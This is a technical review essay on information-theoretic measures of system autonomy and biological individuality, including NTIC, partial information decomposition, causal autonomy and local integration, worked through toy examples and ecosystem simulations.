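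NTIC came to be seen as a measure of modelling because of cases like an animal in a windowless room that still wakes at dawn. If its environment alternates between day and night and its internal clock alternates in step, then A* is 1, A and nC are 0, and NTIC is 1. The animal stays in step with the world outside without needing new information. Such a system seems to have internalised how its environment changes. Bertschinger and colleagues described NTIC as a notion of modelling that doesn't require finding an explicit representation inside the system, which would be useful for organisms whose internal states are hard to interpret.

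But the shadow also has an NTIC of 1 bit. *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness* (Chang, Biehl and colleagues, 2019) proposes that a process is conscious when it is non-trivially closed at a suitable scale. The paper acknowledges that a system can score highly either by modelling its environment or by passively copying it, but argues that real sensors are noisy and that noise lowers a copying system's score more. If a sensor misreads a fixed environmental bit one time in ten, two successive readings disagree 18% of the time, so a system that copies its latest reading has an NTIC of only 0.32 bits. A system that keeps a running tally of its readings can eventually identify the true bit almost without error, and its NTIC approaches 1 bit. The argument works for noisy sensors, but it doesn't lower the shadow's score, because light copies the outline of a car very reliably.

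Biehl and Kanai (2020), in *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, tested the modelling interpretation on a system that clearly has a model. A Bayesian learner estimating the bias of a coin starts with a probability distribution over the possible biases and revises it after every toss. For one common choice of initial distribution, two numbers, called hyperparameters, describe the learner's whole belief, and each toss adds one to the number for heads or the number for tails. Given enough tosses, the belief settles on the coin's true bias, so this system ought to score highly on a measure of modelling.

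Biehl and Kanai used the original form of NTIC, which treats the whole series of past tosses as the environment. They proved that NTIC then equals the entropy of the tally minus the entropy of a single toss. For a fair coin this is 0 bits after one toss, 0.5 after two, 1.71 after ten and 3.37 after a hundred, and it grows without limit. The system passes the test, but it never becomes closed, because each new toss brings in 1 bit that couldn't have been predicted from the tally. Albantakis concludes more generally that a high NTIC doesn't guarantee a low flow of information from the environment, so it can't replace nC.

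The result supports the modelling interpretation less than it first appears to. Biehl and Kanai fixed the coin's bias in their calculation, and when the bias is fixed, past tosses don't help to predict later ones. The score therefore grows only because the record of past tosses gets longer, and a turnstile that counts men and women entering a stadium would get the same score. The score also depends on how much of the past the investigator includes in the environment. If the environment is only the latest toss, as in the table of one-bit mechanisms, Biehl and Kanai's formula gives the same learner −0.5 bits after two tosses of a fair coin and −0.92 after ten, and the score approaches −1, that of the push-button lamp, as the tosses continue. It falls because the new tally is the old tally plus the toss, so the information these two provide about the new tally is mostly synergistic.

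Biehl and Kanai then asked whether the score for a single toss could show how much the learner had learned from it. It can't, because what someone learns depends on what they believed beforehand. A learner who starts as if they had already seen a thousand heads and a thousand tails learns almost nothing from one more head. A learner who starts as if they had seen one of each learns a good deal from it, but the single-toss score is the same.

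### What intervention settles

An experimenter could find out whether the owner or the inspector controls the café by opening or shutting it at random without changing the sign. If the café stays as the experimenter left it, its own state determines what it does next, but if it goes back to matching the sign, the sign determines what it does.

Bertschinger and colleagues' causal measure of autonomy applies this idea when the investigator knows how the parts interact. Albantakis explains that the formula for self-prediction stays the same, but the probabilities come from setting the system's present state from outside instead of observing it. The investigator sets each state as often as the system normally occupies it, but independently of the environment, which breaks any correlation between system and environment. A also has a causal version. Under intervention, the system that keeps its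 own bit still has a self-prediction of 1 bit. The passive imprint's self-prediction drops from 1 bit to 0, because a shadow altered with a torch returns to the shape of the car as soon as the torch is off.

A related measure, effective information, weights every possible state equally. Suppose a switch is on in nine runs out of ten and never moves during a run. Its causal self-prediction is 0.47 bits, which is how much its state determines in practice. Its effective information is 1 bit, because its state could determine that much if both positions were equally common.

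Intervention resolves cases where two directions of influence are possible, but Bertschinger and colleagues concede that it doesn't resolve synergy. An experimenter can learn exactly how the push-button lamp works by setting it to lit or dark and either pressing the button or not. Changing either the lamp's present state or the press always reverses the lamp's next state if the other is held fixed, but neither has any control if the other varies at random. Even when the mechanism is fully known, there is no fact about which part of the bit comes from the lamp and which from the person pressing the button.

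The division also shifts with that person's habits. If they press one time in ten instead of half the time, the lamp's A* rises from 0 to 0.53 bits and nC falls from 1 to 0.47, although the lamp itself hasn't changed. A stays at 1. Ingel and colleagues leave open how to treat synergy, but suggest excluding it and counting only the information unique to the system, because they argue that autonomy has more to do with what the system alone provides. Under this proposal, the push-button lamp would have no autonomy.

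### Gliders and a self-repairing membrane

Bertschinger and colleagues then applied their measure to simple automata, an agent moving in space and two systems that artificial life researchers often use as stand-ins for organisms. One was the glider, a pattern of five live cells in the Game of Life that passes through four shapes and ends up one cell further along the diagonal. The other was the tessellation automaton that Francisco Varela, Humberto Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published in 1974 to illustrate autopoiesis, the idea that a living thing continually produces the parts it is made of. This work led Bertschinger and colleagues to question the "seemingly innocent system-environment distinction" that they had taken for granted in their definitions.

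A lone glider on an empty grid scores differently depending on whether the investigator lets the system move, even though the grid and its rules stay the same. If the system is the pattern itself, wherever it is, and its four shapes are equally likely at the start, then its present shape determines its next one, so A* and A are both 2 bits and nC is 0. But a clock hand with four positions gets the same scores, and the glider's closure is trivial because its surroundings are always blank. If the system is instead a fixed block of cells, the glider arrives from outside, crosses the block and leaves. Its arrival adds to nC, and once it has gone, the block contains no pattern to predict. Putting other patterns on the grid would make the closure less trivial, but a glider that hits something usually breaks up, and the investigator then has to decide which cells, if any, are still the system.

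Varela's automaton is a harder test because the system makes its own boundary. A catalyst particle turns nearby substrate particles into links, which join into a closed chain around the catalyst. Substrate can pass through the chain, but the catalyst can't. Links decay at random, and new ones fill the gaps. Because the substrate comes from outside, this cell can't be closed in the way a lone glider is.

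The repairs raise a more general problem. A* counts only differences between possible pasts that last, and fast repair erases them. Suppose that at one position in a simplified membrane, an intact link breaks with a probability of 10% at each step, and a gap fills with a probability of 90%. The position is then 90% likely to be intact at the next step whether or not it is intact now, so its present state gives no information about its next one, and A* is 0. In an inert ring that never decays or repairs itself, where a given link is present in half the runs and missing in the rest, A* is 1 bit.

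A* can't exceed the entropy of the system's states, so a system that holds itself perfectly steady has an A* of zero. In the deterministic agents that Albantakis evolved in simulation, self-prediction followed entropy almost exactly. This is a problem for a measure of autonomy, because keeping steady in a changing environment is one of the main things organisms do for themselves. An investigator can partly avoid the problem by recording variables that differ between individuals and persist, such as genes, and leaving out the ones the organism regulates, but this requires knowing a good deal about the organism beforehand.

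### Estimating autonomy from time series

All of these quantities require probabilities for combinations of S', S and E, and the number of combinations grows quickly. In one experiment, Ingel and colleagues sorted an agent's memory into 15 values and gave its environment six states, which allows 1,350 combinations. They estimated the probabilities from 600 recorded steps at a time. Many of the combinations never occur, but with data this sparse, estimates based on simple counts still tend to show dependence where there is none.

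Seth (2007), in *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling*, introduced a measure that needs much less data. It adapts Granger causality, a statistical test of whether the past of one variable improves predictions of another. G-autonomy tests whether a system's own past improves predictions of its future, beyond what the past of its environment provides. The calculation takes three steps:

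1. Fit a linear equation that predicts the system's next value from past values of the environment, and find the variance of its errors.
2. Add the system's own past values to the equation, fit it again and find the new variance.
3. Take the logarithm of the first variance divided by the second.

If the system's own past cuts the variance of the errors to a quarter, G-autonomy is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. G-autonomy corresponds to A_m, not A*, because the environment's past is in both equations. Barnett, Barrett and Seth show in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that the link between prediction errors and information is exact when the variables' joint distribution is Gaussian (the many-variable form of the bell curve). By the same algebra, cutting the variance to a quarter corresponds to an A_m of exactly 1 bit.

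Suppose that each hour a room's temperature keeps a fraction a of its departure from the average, while the weather and small random disturbances inside the room push it up or down. With a long enough record of the weather, the ratio of the two variances is 1/(1 − a²), or about 4 when a is 0.87. The strength of the weather's effect doesn't appear in the formula because both equations already account for the weather. G-autonomy depends only on how long disturbances inside the room persist, so a thick-walled cellar can have more of it than a tent.

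Seth's *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010) applied the measure to a simulation of predators and prey and found that evolutionary adaptation increased G-autonomy. This is a more demanding test than the one-bit mechanisms, because nobody had built the result into the rules. As the agents adapted, their own past became more useful for predicting them, relative to the past of their surroundings. However, the room shows that a system can score well without adapting. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010) then reformulated the measure for systems described by several variables, which would include almost any organism.

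Linear equations can miss nonlinear dependence. When someone presses the button at random half the time, the push-button lamp's next state correlates with neither its present state nor the press. A linear equation therefore predicts the next state no better with the lamp's past than without it, so the lamp's G-autonomy is 0 even though its A is 1 bit.

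## Which aggregates carry information from their past into their future?

In the 2020 version of their theory, Krakauer and colleagues use the quantities A*, A and nC to decide which aggregates are individuals, rather than to describe a system that an investigator has already picked out. They propose that an individual is an aggregate that carries information from its past into its future while keeping some integrity. The closer this information comes to the maximum possible, the stronger the evidence that the aggregate is an individual.

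### Individuality without membranes or offspring

Biologists usually recognise an individual by its skin or membrane, its ability to reproduce, or the genes its parts share. Krakauer and colleagues think a membrane may be just one way of holding together, so a definition that relies on it will miss individuals that hold together in another way. In many ant species, most workers never reproduce and neither does the colony, yet the colony adapts to changes around it. A virus has genes for only a small fraction of the proteins that go into a new virus and takes the rest from its host's cell. A human body contains about as many microbial cells as human ones. Ideally, they write, visitors to another planet could use a procedure to find individuals there without knowing what kind of life to expect.

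On this view, individuality comes in degrees, so a virus can have some and a rabbit more. It can appear at any level of organisation, from molecules to cultures, and individuals can be nested, as cells are in bodies. An ant and its colony can therefore both be individuals. But the theory still has to explain why the colony is a better candidate than the colony minus a hundred ants, or the colony plus a nearby stone.

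### Three forms of individuality from four kinds of information

*Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) introduced partial information decomposition, the method used to separate the four one-bit mechanisms into shared, unique and synergistic information.

The parts are related to ordinary mutual information by three equations:

I(S';S) = shared + unique to system

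I(S';E) = shared + unique to environment

I(S';S,E) = shared + unique to system + unique to environment + synergistic

Krakauer and colleagues interpret shared information as adaptation, because an organism that has learned or inherited regularities of its surroundings carries them inside it. They interpret unique information as memory and synergistic information as regulation. Each of their three forms of individuality is the sum of two of these quantities. Quanta Magazine's *What Is an Individual?* gives mammals, ant colonies and tornadoes as examples, and a summary by the Santa Fe Institute adds coral reefs and whirlpools.

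| Form | Measure | Parts it adds | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organismal | A* | Shared, unique to system | Mammals, birds |
| Colonial | A | Synergistic, unique to system | Ant colonies, spider webs, coral reefs |
| Environmentally determined | nC | Synergistic, unique to environment | Tornadoes, whirlpools |

*Sources: Krakauer and colleagues, Quanta Magazine, Santa Fe Institute.*

Krakauer and colleagues call NTIC, the difference between the first two measures, environmental coding. They interpret it as a balance between nature and nurture, high for systems that start with the information they need about their environment and low for those that depend more on continuing interaction with it.

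The examples are illustrations rather than measurements, and the labels don't always fit the formulas. According to Krakauer and colleagues, a system whose nC is at its minimum is insensitive to its environment and so is neither organismal nor colonial. But a system that keeps its own bit has an nC of 0 and the highest possible A* and A.

### The missing equation

The left-hand sides of the three equations can come from data, but the equations contain four unknown parts. Solving for them requires a fourth equation, and researchers disagree about what it should be.

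For example, suppose a notebook has two pages. One has either "yes" or "no" written on it from long ago. On the other, the owner records each day whether it is raining, replacing yesterday's entry. If the answer and the weather are as unpredictable as two separate coin tosses, the notebook's present state gives 1 bit about its next state, the weather gives 1 bit, and the two together give 2. These values fit the common-sense view that the old answer is unique to the notebook and the rain is unique to the environment, but they fit 1 bit of shared information and 1 bit of synergy equally well.

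Williams and Beer's own measure gives the second answer. For each possible outcome, it calculates how much information each source provides and keeps the smaller amount, then averages these amounts across outcomes. The notebook and the weather each provide 1 bit about every outcome, so the measure counts 1 bit as shared, even though one bit concerns an old answer and the other concerns rain. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) reviews the objections to this measure, including that it compares amounts of information regardless of whether the content is the same.

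*Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains an alternative by Bertschinger and colleagues that comes from game theory. If a source has unique information, someone who sees only that source should be able to prove that they know something the other source doesn't provide. The unique information in S is the lowest value that I(S';S|E) can take when the relationship between S and E can vary but each one's relationship to S' stays fixed. For the notebook, this gives 1 bit unique to each source, as common sense suggests.

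Researchers disagree about whether two independent sources can share information about a target. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) considers a target with four states, where each of two sources specifies one bit, and argues that each bit remains unique to its source even if we rename the states 0, 1, 2 and 3. Liardi and colleagues describe the opposite view, that the sources share information because they rule out some of the same possibilities. They count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus.

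Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, prove that no decomposition can have all three of these properties: its terms are never negative, relabelling the states doesn't change them, and the information about a two-part target is the sum of what the sources provide about one part and what they add about the other once the first is known. Ordinary mutual information has all three, but any decomposition of it must lack at least one.

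The dispute affects how to interpret A*, A, nC and NTIC, but not their values, which an investigator can calculate without separating the parts. The notebook has an A* of 1 bit under every approach, but the investigator's choice among the 19 or more approaches determines whether that bit counts as memory or adaptation. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge the dispute and use the decomposition only to support intuition.

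### Two units and three couplings

The theory's one numerical example has a system and an environment with two states each, −1 and +1. Both update at the same time, and the system's rule is:

P(S' = +1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(δ + αS + βE + γSE)))

The constant δ biases the system towards one state. The other constants determine how strongly the system's next state depends on its current state (α), the environment's state (β) and the product of the two (γ). The product is +1 when the states match and −1 when they differ, so a large γ makes the system behave like the push-button lamp. Krakauer and colleagues varied these couplings, first with an environment that was random at every step and then with one that tended to keep its state.

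The table gives results from their formula with δ set to 0. The persistent environment keeps its state about 98% of the time, as in their second set of calculations.

| α | β | γ | Environment | A* (bits) | A (bits) | nC (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | Random | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | Random | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | Random | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | Random | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |
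| 0 | 2 | 0 | Persistent | 0.70 | 0 | 0.17 |

In the first three rows, α stays the same while γ rises. When γ is 0, the organismal and colonial scores are equal because all the information is unique to the system. As γ rises, the organismal score falls to almost nothing, while the colonial score and environmental determination become nearly identical because both consist almost entirely of synergy. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that stronger coupling of this kind makes colonial individuals appear and makes organismal ones disappear except where α is high enough to offset it.

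The system follows the same rule in the last two rows, copying its environment with occasional errors. It scores 0 as an organism when the environment is random and 0.70 when the environment is persistent. The rise comes entirely from the steadier environment, as it did for the shadow of the parked car. Krakauer and colleagues instead say that the system has adapted to its environment and internalised the flow of information from it.

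### Why a larger system always scores at least as well

In 2014, Krakauer and colleagues said their purpose was to extract the boundaries between systems and environments with an algorithm, and they expected spurious aggregations to fail to propagate information. By 2020, Krakauer and colleagues had shown why A* and A can't do this alone. Neither score ever falls when the system gains a variable. If M is a variable moved from the environment into the system, the organismal score becomes:

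A*(S and M) = A*(S) + I(M';S|S') + I(S',M';M|S)

The first added term is the information that the old system's present state provides about M's next state beyond what the old system's next state provides. The second is the information that M's present state adds to a prediction of the enlarged system. Mutual information can't be negative, so neither term can lower the score. A similar calculation applies to A.

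Adding even an unrelated memory to a system raises its A*. Suppose a bacterium has an A* of 3 bits, and a coin that nobody touches lies on a table in another country, equally likely to show heads or tails. The coin's current face gives 1 bit about its face at the next step and nothing about the bacterium, so the bacterium and coin together have an A* of 4 bits. With ten such coins, A* is 13 bits. A rises by the same amounts, and nC doesn't change.

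Krakauer and colleagues suggest that if an extra variable adds no information, the investigator has included it needlessly. This test excludes a coin tossed at every step but not a coin left lying still. They also say that we have grounds for enlarging a system when its individuality score rises and environmental determination (nC) falls. This stricter test excludes the resting coin, because adding it leaves nC unchanged.

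The stricter test has the opposite fault. It can count parts of the environment as parts of a system that merely responds to them. Suppose a gauge shows whether a sealed tank is full or empty and misreads it one time in ten. The gauge alone has an A* of 0.32 bits and an nC of 0.21 bits. Including the tank raises A* to 1 bit and lowers nC to 0, so the test counts the tank as part of the gauge. It could likewise count a steady food supply as part of the creature that depends on it.

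Krakauer and colleagues say that a researcher would have to penalize system size to find precise boundaries. A fixed penalty per variable isn't enough. If every variable has two states, a penalty of less than 1 bit per variable still includes the resting coin, which adds a full bit. A penalty of more than 1 bit excludes everything, because the past of a system with K such variables can't give more than K bits of information about its future, so an empty system would score better than any organism. A useful penalty would have to depend on how the variables are related as well as how many there are.

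One way to identify such aggregates is to ask which variables are needed to recover a particular change. In *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) perturbs a region of a cellular automaton and looks for later regions from which the perturbation can be recovered. These regions must also be connected and close to the smallest size that works, which rules out regions that allow recovery only because they contain nearly everything. For example, a coin elsewhere would not help recover a change made to a bacterium. However, Doubrovinski considers every possible starting region, so the result is a nested family of individuals rather than one preferred boundary.

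### From association to causation

In *Adding causality to the information-theoretic perspective on individuality*, Bourrat (2024) accepts that individuals propagate information but argues that the measures don't capture this. One problem is that nC describes what the environment contributes to the system, while individuality should concern the system's relation to its own future. A television showing random static from an outside signal can have a very high nC, even though no information carries over from one frame to the next. A low nC isn't evidence of individuality either, because the current state of a system that the environment doesn't affect may still be a poor predictor of its future state.

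A* does relate the system to its own future, but only by association, so passive imprints such as the shadow can score highly. Bourrat says that something passively reconstructed in this way is not an individual. nC and A are associative too. Bourrat's replacement is:

Â = I(S';Ŝ)

Here Ŝ is the system's present state when someone sets it from outside. The formula is close to Bertschinger and colleagues' causal measure of autonomy, and both give the shadow a score of 0. Bourrat is surprised that the theory of individuality didn't use the earlier measure.

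Bourrat also argues that an investigator could use A in place of Â in Krakauer and colleagues' model, because conditioning on the environment removes the environment's influence as a common cause. But the cases in the previous section show that A can be larger or smaller than Â, even in models this small.

| Case | A* (bits) | A (bits) | Â (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System that keeps its own bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
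| Shadow of a parked car | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Café whose owner sets the sign | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lamp whose button someone presses half the time | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For the café, A is too low because conditioning on the sign discounts the café's own influence. For the lamp, A is higher than Â. A measures the lamp's influence separately for each choice the person at the button makes, while Â averages over those choices first. Conditioning and intervention both give the right answer for the shadow, but conditioning is not a general substitute for intervention.

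Intervention also doesn't solve the boundary problem. Setting the resting coin to heads or tails determines what it shows next, so adding it to the bacterium raises Â by 1 bit. Bourrat concedes that Â can't distinguish a whole organism from a tissue or half an organism, and tentatively suggests looking for individuals only at the coarsest level of description where Â is highest. If unrelated memories were available, that level would include all of them.

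### Which states should the experimenter set?

To calculate Â, an experimenter must decide how often to set each state. Bourrat allows a uniform distribution, the distribution in the population under study, or some normal range, depending on what the measure is meant to explain. For organisms, this choice can affect Â more than any feature of the system does.

A cell might have 1,000 possible configurations, only ten of which are alive. Each living configuration stays as it is, while each dead one collapses into the same debris. If the experimenter sets only the living configurations, equally often, Â is 3.32 bits. If the experimenter sets all 1,000 equally often, Â is only 0.11 bits because most trials start with a dead cell and end with the same debris. But if dead cells kept their shape, setting all 1,000 equally often would give 9.97 bits, and Â would mainly measure how well dead cells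 last.

Doubrovinski uses uniform interventions and runs into a version of this problem, because a random change to a region that includes a membrane almost always opens the membrane. Doubrovinski concludes that the membrane must repair itself after such changes for the method to pick out an enclosed region non-trivially. But uniform interventions have the advantage of not requiring population statistics, which may be unavailable when nobody yet knows what the individuals are.

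Using the population's own distribution avoids testing mostly dead organisms, but it brings back the problem A* has with steady systems, because cells that all regulate themselves into the same state get an Â of 0. A normal range of living states seems the most sensible choice for comparing organisms, but choosing it requires knowing what is normal for the organism, which the visitors to another planet wouldn't know.

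### When a group becomes an individual

Bourrat applies Â to evolutionary transitions in individuality, in which things that once lived separately, such as cells, come to form a larger individual, such as an animal. Biologists often study selection on groups with the Price equation, which relates changes in a trait to differences in fitness. They first have to divide the population into groups. The equation doesn't determine how to do this, but a measure of individuality could justify a particular division.

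Bourrat proposes comparing a candidate group with a smaller individual that everyone already accepts. The group qualifies as a potential individual if its Â, divided by the entropy of its states, is at least as high as the accepted individual's was before the transition. Its Â should also vary little when an experimenter changes the environment. Outside conditions, known as an ecological scaffold, may hold the group together at first, and if it falls apart without them, the transition isn't complete.

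Dividing Â by entropy prevents a group from scoring higher just because it has more possible states, but it doesn't exclude the coin. If the bacterium has an Â of 3 bits and an entropy of 5 bits, its ratio is 0.60. Adding the coin raises Â to 4 bits and entropy to 6 bits, so the ratio rises to 0.67. Testing the group in a changed environment doesn't exclude the coin either, because nothing in the environment affects it.

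### Groups of species in a simulated ecosystem

*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* (Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether groups of species can score higher than single species in a model with no predefined groups. The model is a simulation called Tangled Nature, in which each species is a string of ten binary digits, so there are 1,024 possible species. Each possible interaction between species has a 25% chance of existing, and its strength is a random number between −1 and 1. Two species can therefore help each other, compete, or act as predator and prey.

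At each step of the simulation:

1. The program picks an organism at random and kills it with a probability of 20%.
2. It picks another at random, which may reproduce. The chance of this rises with its species' fitness, which is 33 times the average influence it receives from the organisms present, minus the total population divided by 143.
3. Each digit of the offspring's string may flip, with a probability equal to the mutation rate. A single flip makes the offspring a member of a different species.

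At a mutation rate of 0.01, about 10% of offspring belong to a new species, and at 0.05 about 40% do. When the rate is low, a small set of species usually remains stable for a long time until a new mutant disrupts it. A disorderly period follows, and then another set of species takes over.

Rajpal and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of 100,000 generations for each mutation rate. They sampled groups of one to 15 species, starting with the most populous, and calculated each group's organismal score, which they divided by the number of species:

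score = I(S(t);S(t+1)) / K

S(t) lists the populations of the K species in generation t. Because the ecosystem keeps changing, the probabilities come from comparing many runs at the same generation instead of following one run through time. A group therefore scores well when differences between runs in one generation persist into the next.

| Mutation rate | Best group size | State of the ecosystem |
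|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.03 | 5 or 6 | Stable periods separated by reorganisations |
| 0.04 | 3 | Diversity of species at its peak |
| 0.042 to 0.045 | 1 | Much more time spent reorganising |
| 0.05 and above | None | No lasting populations |

*Source: Rajpal and colleagues.*

At the lower mutation rates, groups of three to nine species had higher average scores than single species. This advantage disappeared shortly before the error threshold, the mutation rate beyond which existing populations give no information about future ones. At a rate of 0.042, the ecosystem spent about as much time reorganising as in stable periods. Around this rate, the average score of single species peaked, while the average for groups of six was falling.

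The best evidence that the groups reflect something real is a control simulation in which Rajpal and colleagues gave every interaction the same strength and found no organisation beyond pairs. In the original model, high-scoring groups of six had very unequal interactions, with marked predator–prey relationships, and this asymmetry faded near the error threshold. The researchers also found signs of higher-order organisation using the other measures of individuality, including ones that take the environment into account.

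The control also helps address a possible sampling bias. The average for single species covers at most 1,024 species, including rare ones, but there are so many groups of six that a sample starting with the most populous may never reach the rare ones. Common species could then raise the average for groups even if grouping itself had no effect. If the control used the same sampling, that bias alone can't explain the result for five or six species.

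Rajpal and colleagues also argue that the groups imply selection above the level of the species. A high score shows that a group's present populations predict its next ones, as we would expect if selection favoured lasting sets of interactions. But this doesn't show that groups compete or that some outlast others because of their structure. *Tangled Nature* (2018), an earlier account of the model, looked for selection on groups through the direction of information flow. If selection acts only on individuals, information should flow only from individuals to the group. In early stable periods, it flowed mainly in that direction. The two findings are compatible, since a group can be predictable before it has much influence on its members.

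### What dividing by group size does

Dividing by the number of species stops a group's score from growing just because the group is larger. Rajpal and colleagues introduced the division to correct for a bias that arises when estimating mutual information with more variables, but it also changes the boundary rule, because a new member now raises the score only if it adds more than the group's current average per species.

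Dividing A* by the number of members stops larger aggregates from scoring higher just because they are larger, but it doesn't require a member to have any connection to the others. If six species have a joint A* of 1.8 bits, their score is 0.30. Adding the resting coin raises the total to 2.8 bits and the score to 0.40, so the coin is still included. A seventh species that interacts with the group but adds only 0.2 bits would lower the score to 0.29 and be left out.

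The division also favours some kinds of organisation. If the members of a group are independent and equally predictable, the score is the same at every size. A group scores higher than the average of its members taken separately only if their joint past predicts more about their joint future than the separate predictions add up to. In an extreme case, two species swap population sizes every generation. If each is equally likely to start high or low, neither species' current size predicts its own next size, but the two current sizes together predict both next sizes. The pair therefore scores 1 bit per species, while each species alone scores 0.

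Species that move together have the opposite problem. Suppose ten species are either all abundant or all scarce throughout a run. Each one scores 1 bit, but the ten together also carry only 1 bit, so dividing by the number of species gives the group a score of 0.1. The more closely a group's members match one another, the more this division counts against treating them as one individual.

The published scores are also averages over many groups of the same size. A peak at five or six species shows how large the most self-predictive groups tend to be at that mutation rate, but not which species belong together.

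## Can the boundary of a moving or copied pattern be measured?

Each group in the simulated ecosystem was the same list of species in every generation. A glider cannot be defined by a fixed list of cells because it soon leaves all the cells it started on. This is why its autonomy scores changed when the investigator let the system move. Organisms pose the same problem because they move and replace their molecules. Reproduction poses another problem, because a copy can contain everything the original does.

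### Blankets that can't follow an agent

*Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (Abram Demski, 2023) presents an argument that Demski credits to Sam Eisenstat. A Markov blanket is a set of nodes in a graph, which an investigator must choose before knowing their values. If each node stands for a small region of space at one moment, a blanket is easy to draw around an agent that sits still or moves along a predictable path. But suppose a mouse at a fork turns left if it smells cheese there and right otherwise. The nodes in the left passage hold the mouse in some histories and only air in others, so no fixed set of nodes contains all of the mouse and nothing else. Learning which way the mouse went doesn't help, because the independence condition applies to the model before anyone learns the values. A modeller could include one node for the mouse at each moment, wherever it is, but would first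 have to know which parts of the world are the mouse.

Demski withdrew the argument after a commenter pointed out that a blanket doesn't have to consist of nodes in the original graph. Any variables that make inside and outside independent will do, and the temperature of the mouse's skin is such a variable even though the skin keeps moving. But Demski noted that such variables may not correspond to anything in the causal graph, which makes it hard to tell the agent's inputs from its outputs. This matters for the post's main target, the definition of an organism's boundary in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. Another commenter suggested building a second, higher-level causal model and matching interventions in one model to interventions in the other. The first commenter's correction means that a blanket can still describe a moving boundary, but it doesn't provide a way to find that boundary.

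### Patterns instead of variables

Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2016), in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, imagine a simulation of the entire biosphere. If it records particles, an investigator who follows the particles in a bacterium will end up following its waste. If it records what happens at each point in space, the bacterium will swim away from the points under observation. And if the simulation starts with the continents slightly shifted, the particles that made up the bacterium may never belong to any living thing. They credit Krakauer and colleagues' 2014 proposal with solving the first two problems, because it can select different variables at different times. It doesn't solve the third, because its scores average over all histories, so it must select the same variables in every history.

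One proposal treats patterns as the candidates for individuals. A pattern assigns particular values to particular variables at particular times, such as "this cell is on now and its neighbour is on a step later". It occurs in some histories and not in others. The whole life of a bacterium could be a single pattern.

To count as an individual, a pattern must be one in which every part makes the rest more probable. Half a soap bubble lasts only a split second, so where there is half a bubble there is almost certainly a whole one. Half a rock is still a rock, so one half is weaker evidence for the other. Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2017), in *Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks*, turn this idea into a score. For any way of cutting a pattern into parts:

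score of the cut = log₂ [ p(whole pattern) / (p(part 1) × p(part 2) × …) ]

The pattern's complete local integration is the lowest score that any cut gives. If it is above zero, the pattern is an entity.

Suppose three fair bits are all 0. The table compares a case where all three are always equal with one where the first two are always equal and the third is independent. The whole pattern has probability 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second.

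| Cut (scores in bits) | All three equal | Third independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 all separate | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 together, 3 separate | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 together, 2 separate | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 together, 1 separate | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 0 |

Three bits that are always equal could be three observations of one resting coin, so the coin is an entity with a score of 1 bit. A bacterium and a distant coin do not form an entity together, because the cut between them scores 0. This corrects a fault in A*, which rises whenever someone adds an unrelated memory to the system. Taking the lowest score is essential, because the average in the right-hand column is 0.75 bits, and using it would count the unrelated bit as part of the entity.

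Local integration can also track something that moves. For example, in a ring of eight bulbs, one bulb chosen at random is lit at the start, and the light moves one bulb clockwise every second. The pattern "bulb 1 lit, then bulb 2, then bulb 3" and each of its parts have a probability of 1/8, which makes the pattern's lowest score 3 bits. A pattern that stays with bulb 1 ("lit, then dark, then dark") scores only 0.19 bits, because any one bulb is dark most of the time.

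If we add a dark bulb on the far side of the ring to the moving pattern, its score falls from 3 bits to 0.19, but it still counts as an entity because the score is above zero. The drop is a good marker of the edge of the light, but the definition of an entity doesn't use it.

Biehl and colleagues found a similar surplus of entities when they calculated every score for two unrelated bits that never change, over three steps. Each history contained eight entities, all scoring 1 bit. None of them combined the two bits, so the criterion correctly separated unrelated things. But it doesn't show when a thing begins and ends, because a bit's values at the first two steps formed an entity with the same score as its values at all three, and so did its values at the first and third steps without the second.

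The result also holds with some noise. In a second version, the pair of bits had a 3% chance at each step of jumping to one of its other three combinations. New, weakly integrated entities that included both bits appeared, but the original entities remained more than ten times as integrated as any others. For example, a single bit that keeps its value for one step scores 0.97 bits, while both bits keeping their values scores 0.014 bits.

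Biehl and colleagues also prove that the opposite procedure yields the same entities. The procedure is to take a whole history and look for the cuts that make its parts seem most independent, preferring the finest cut at each score. Every part is either a single variable or an entity, and every entity appears in at least one of these cuts. The theorem makes the definition look less arbitrary, but Biehl and colleagues say they know of no formal problem that these entities solve, and that without one the concept might be an artefact.

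### What the search costs

In the 2016 paper, Biehl and colleagues tested the idea on the Game of Life, using a four-by-four grid whose opposite edges join. They calculated only the score for the finest cut, which treats every cell as a separate part. A positive score on this cut is necessary for integration but doesn't guarantee it. Over three steps, a blank grid scored 4.9 and the highest-scoring history 85.4. They then took a history with a moving pattern and compared all the patterns that included 14 cells at each step. The best scored 54.4 and included different cells as the configuration moved. When they shifted the starting configuration down by one cell, the original choice of cells scored only 39.8, while the same choice shifted down by one cell scored 54.4 again.

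The last figure had to match, because the rules are the same everywhere on such a grid. The fall to 39.8 is more informative, because it shows that a choice of cells that scores best in one history can score well below the best in another. But more than one choice had the best score in the original history, and Biehl and colleagues retested only one, so another fixed set might have done well in both. The grid also has only 16 cells, so the search amounted to choosing which two to leave out at each step, and it didn't isolate a glider or any other well-known pattern.

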